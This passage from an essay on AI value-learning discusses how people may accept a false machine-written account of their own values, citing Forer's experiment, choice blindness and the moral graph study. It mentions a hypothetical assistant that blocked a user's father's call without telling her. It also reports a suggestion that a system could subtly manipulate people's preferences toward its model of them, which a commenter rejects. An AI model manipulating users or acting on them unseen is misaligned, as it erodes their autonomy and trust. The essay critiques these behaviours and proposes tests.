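It is also harder to meet than it sounds. Ana first has to find out what the learner believes about her, which she couldn't do when the assistant blocked her father's call without telling her. She then has to notice that the belief is wrong, and the learner may influence whether she does. Finally, the learner has to change its view when she objects. Developers can test this last step by giving the learner objections and checking whether its conclusions change.

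### Whether people notice a wrong account of themselves

A well-written account of someone's values can be convincing even if it is false. Armstrong warns that asking people a question can create a preference they didn't have, and that longer exchanges can create more extreme ones. This is one reason he prefers short hypothetical questions.

He also expects people to resist when a machine tells them what they really want. He suggests involving them in building the account so that they are more likely to accept it. More tentatively, he suggests that if the designers were confident the account was safe, they might want the system to subtly manipulate people's preferences towards it. A commenter replied that people should be free to change the account, and would trust the system less if they discovered the manipulation. This objection seems right, because such a system would make its account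 of Ana true by changing her, and her agreement would no longer be evidence that it had understood her.

Two experiments suggest that people may accept a false account of themselves quite easily. In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test, then gave each of them what looked like an individual description. They all received the same text, but on average they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5. In the other experiment, some people defended choices they hadn't made after experimenters swapped the photographs they had chosen. Neither experiment involved a language model describing a person's values, so they make the worry plausible but don't show how large the effect would be.

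The moral graph study comes closer, but its results could mean either that the interview uncovered participants' values or that it supplied them. Participants reported leaving with a better idea of what mattered to them, which they would do in either case. People who began with ideological slogans felt as well represented as everyone else. Klingefjord and colleagues count this in the method's favour, but we would also expect it if people readily accept a fluent description of themselves.

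The votes about wisdom are even harder to interpret, because the researchers had GPT-4 write stories that made each change look like a gain in wisdom. The graph contained only one small loop, in which the arrows led back to where they started. Approving every story might have produced more loops, but only if GPT-4 had written stories in both directions. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to find out how much a convincing story can sway people.

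Researchers could test this directly by changing one important line on some participants' cards and counting how many people notice. They could also write an equally persuasive story in which someone moves from the supposedly wiser value to the other one, and see whether the votes reverse. An assistant could take a simpler precaution with Ana by asking her to write down why she calls her father before it shows her its own explanation, so that she can compare the two.
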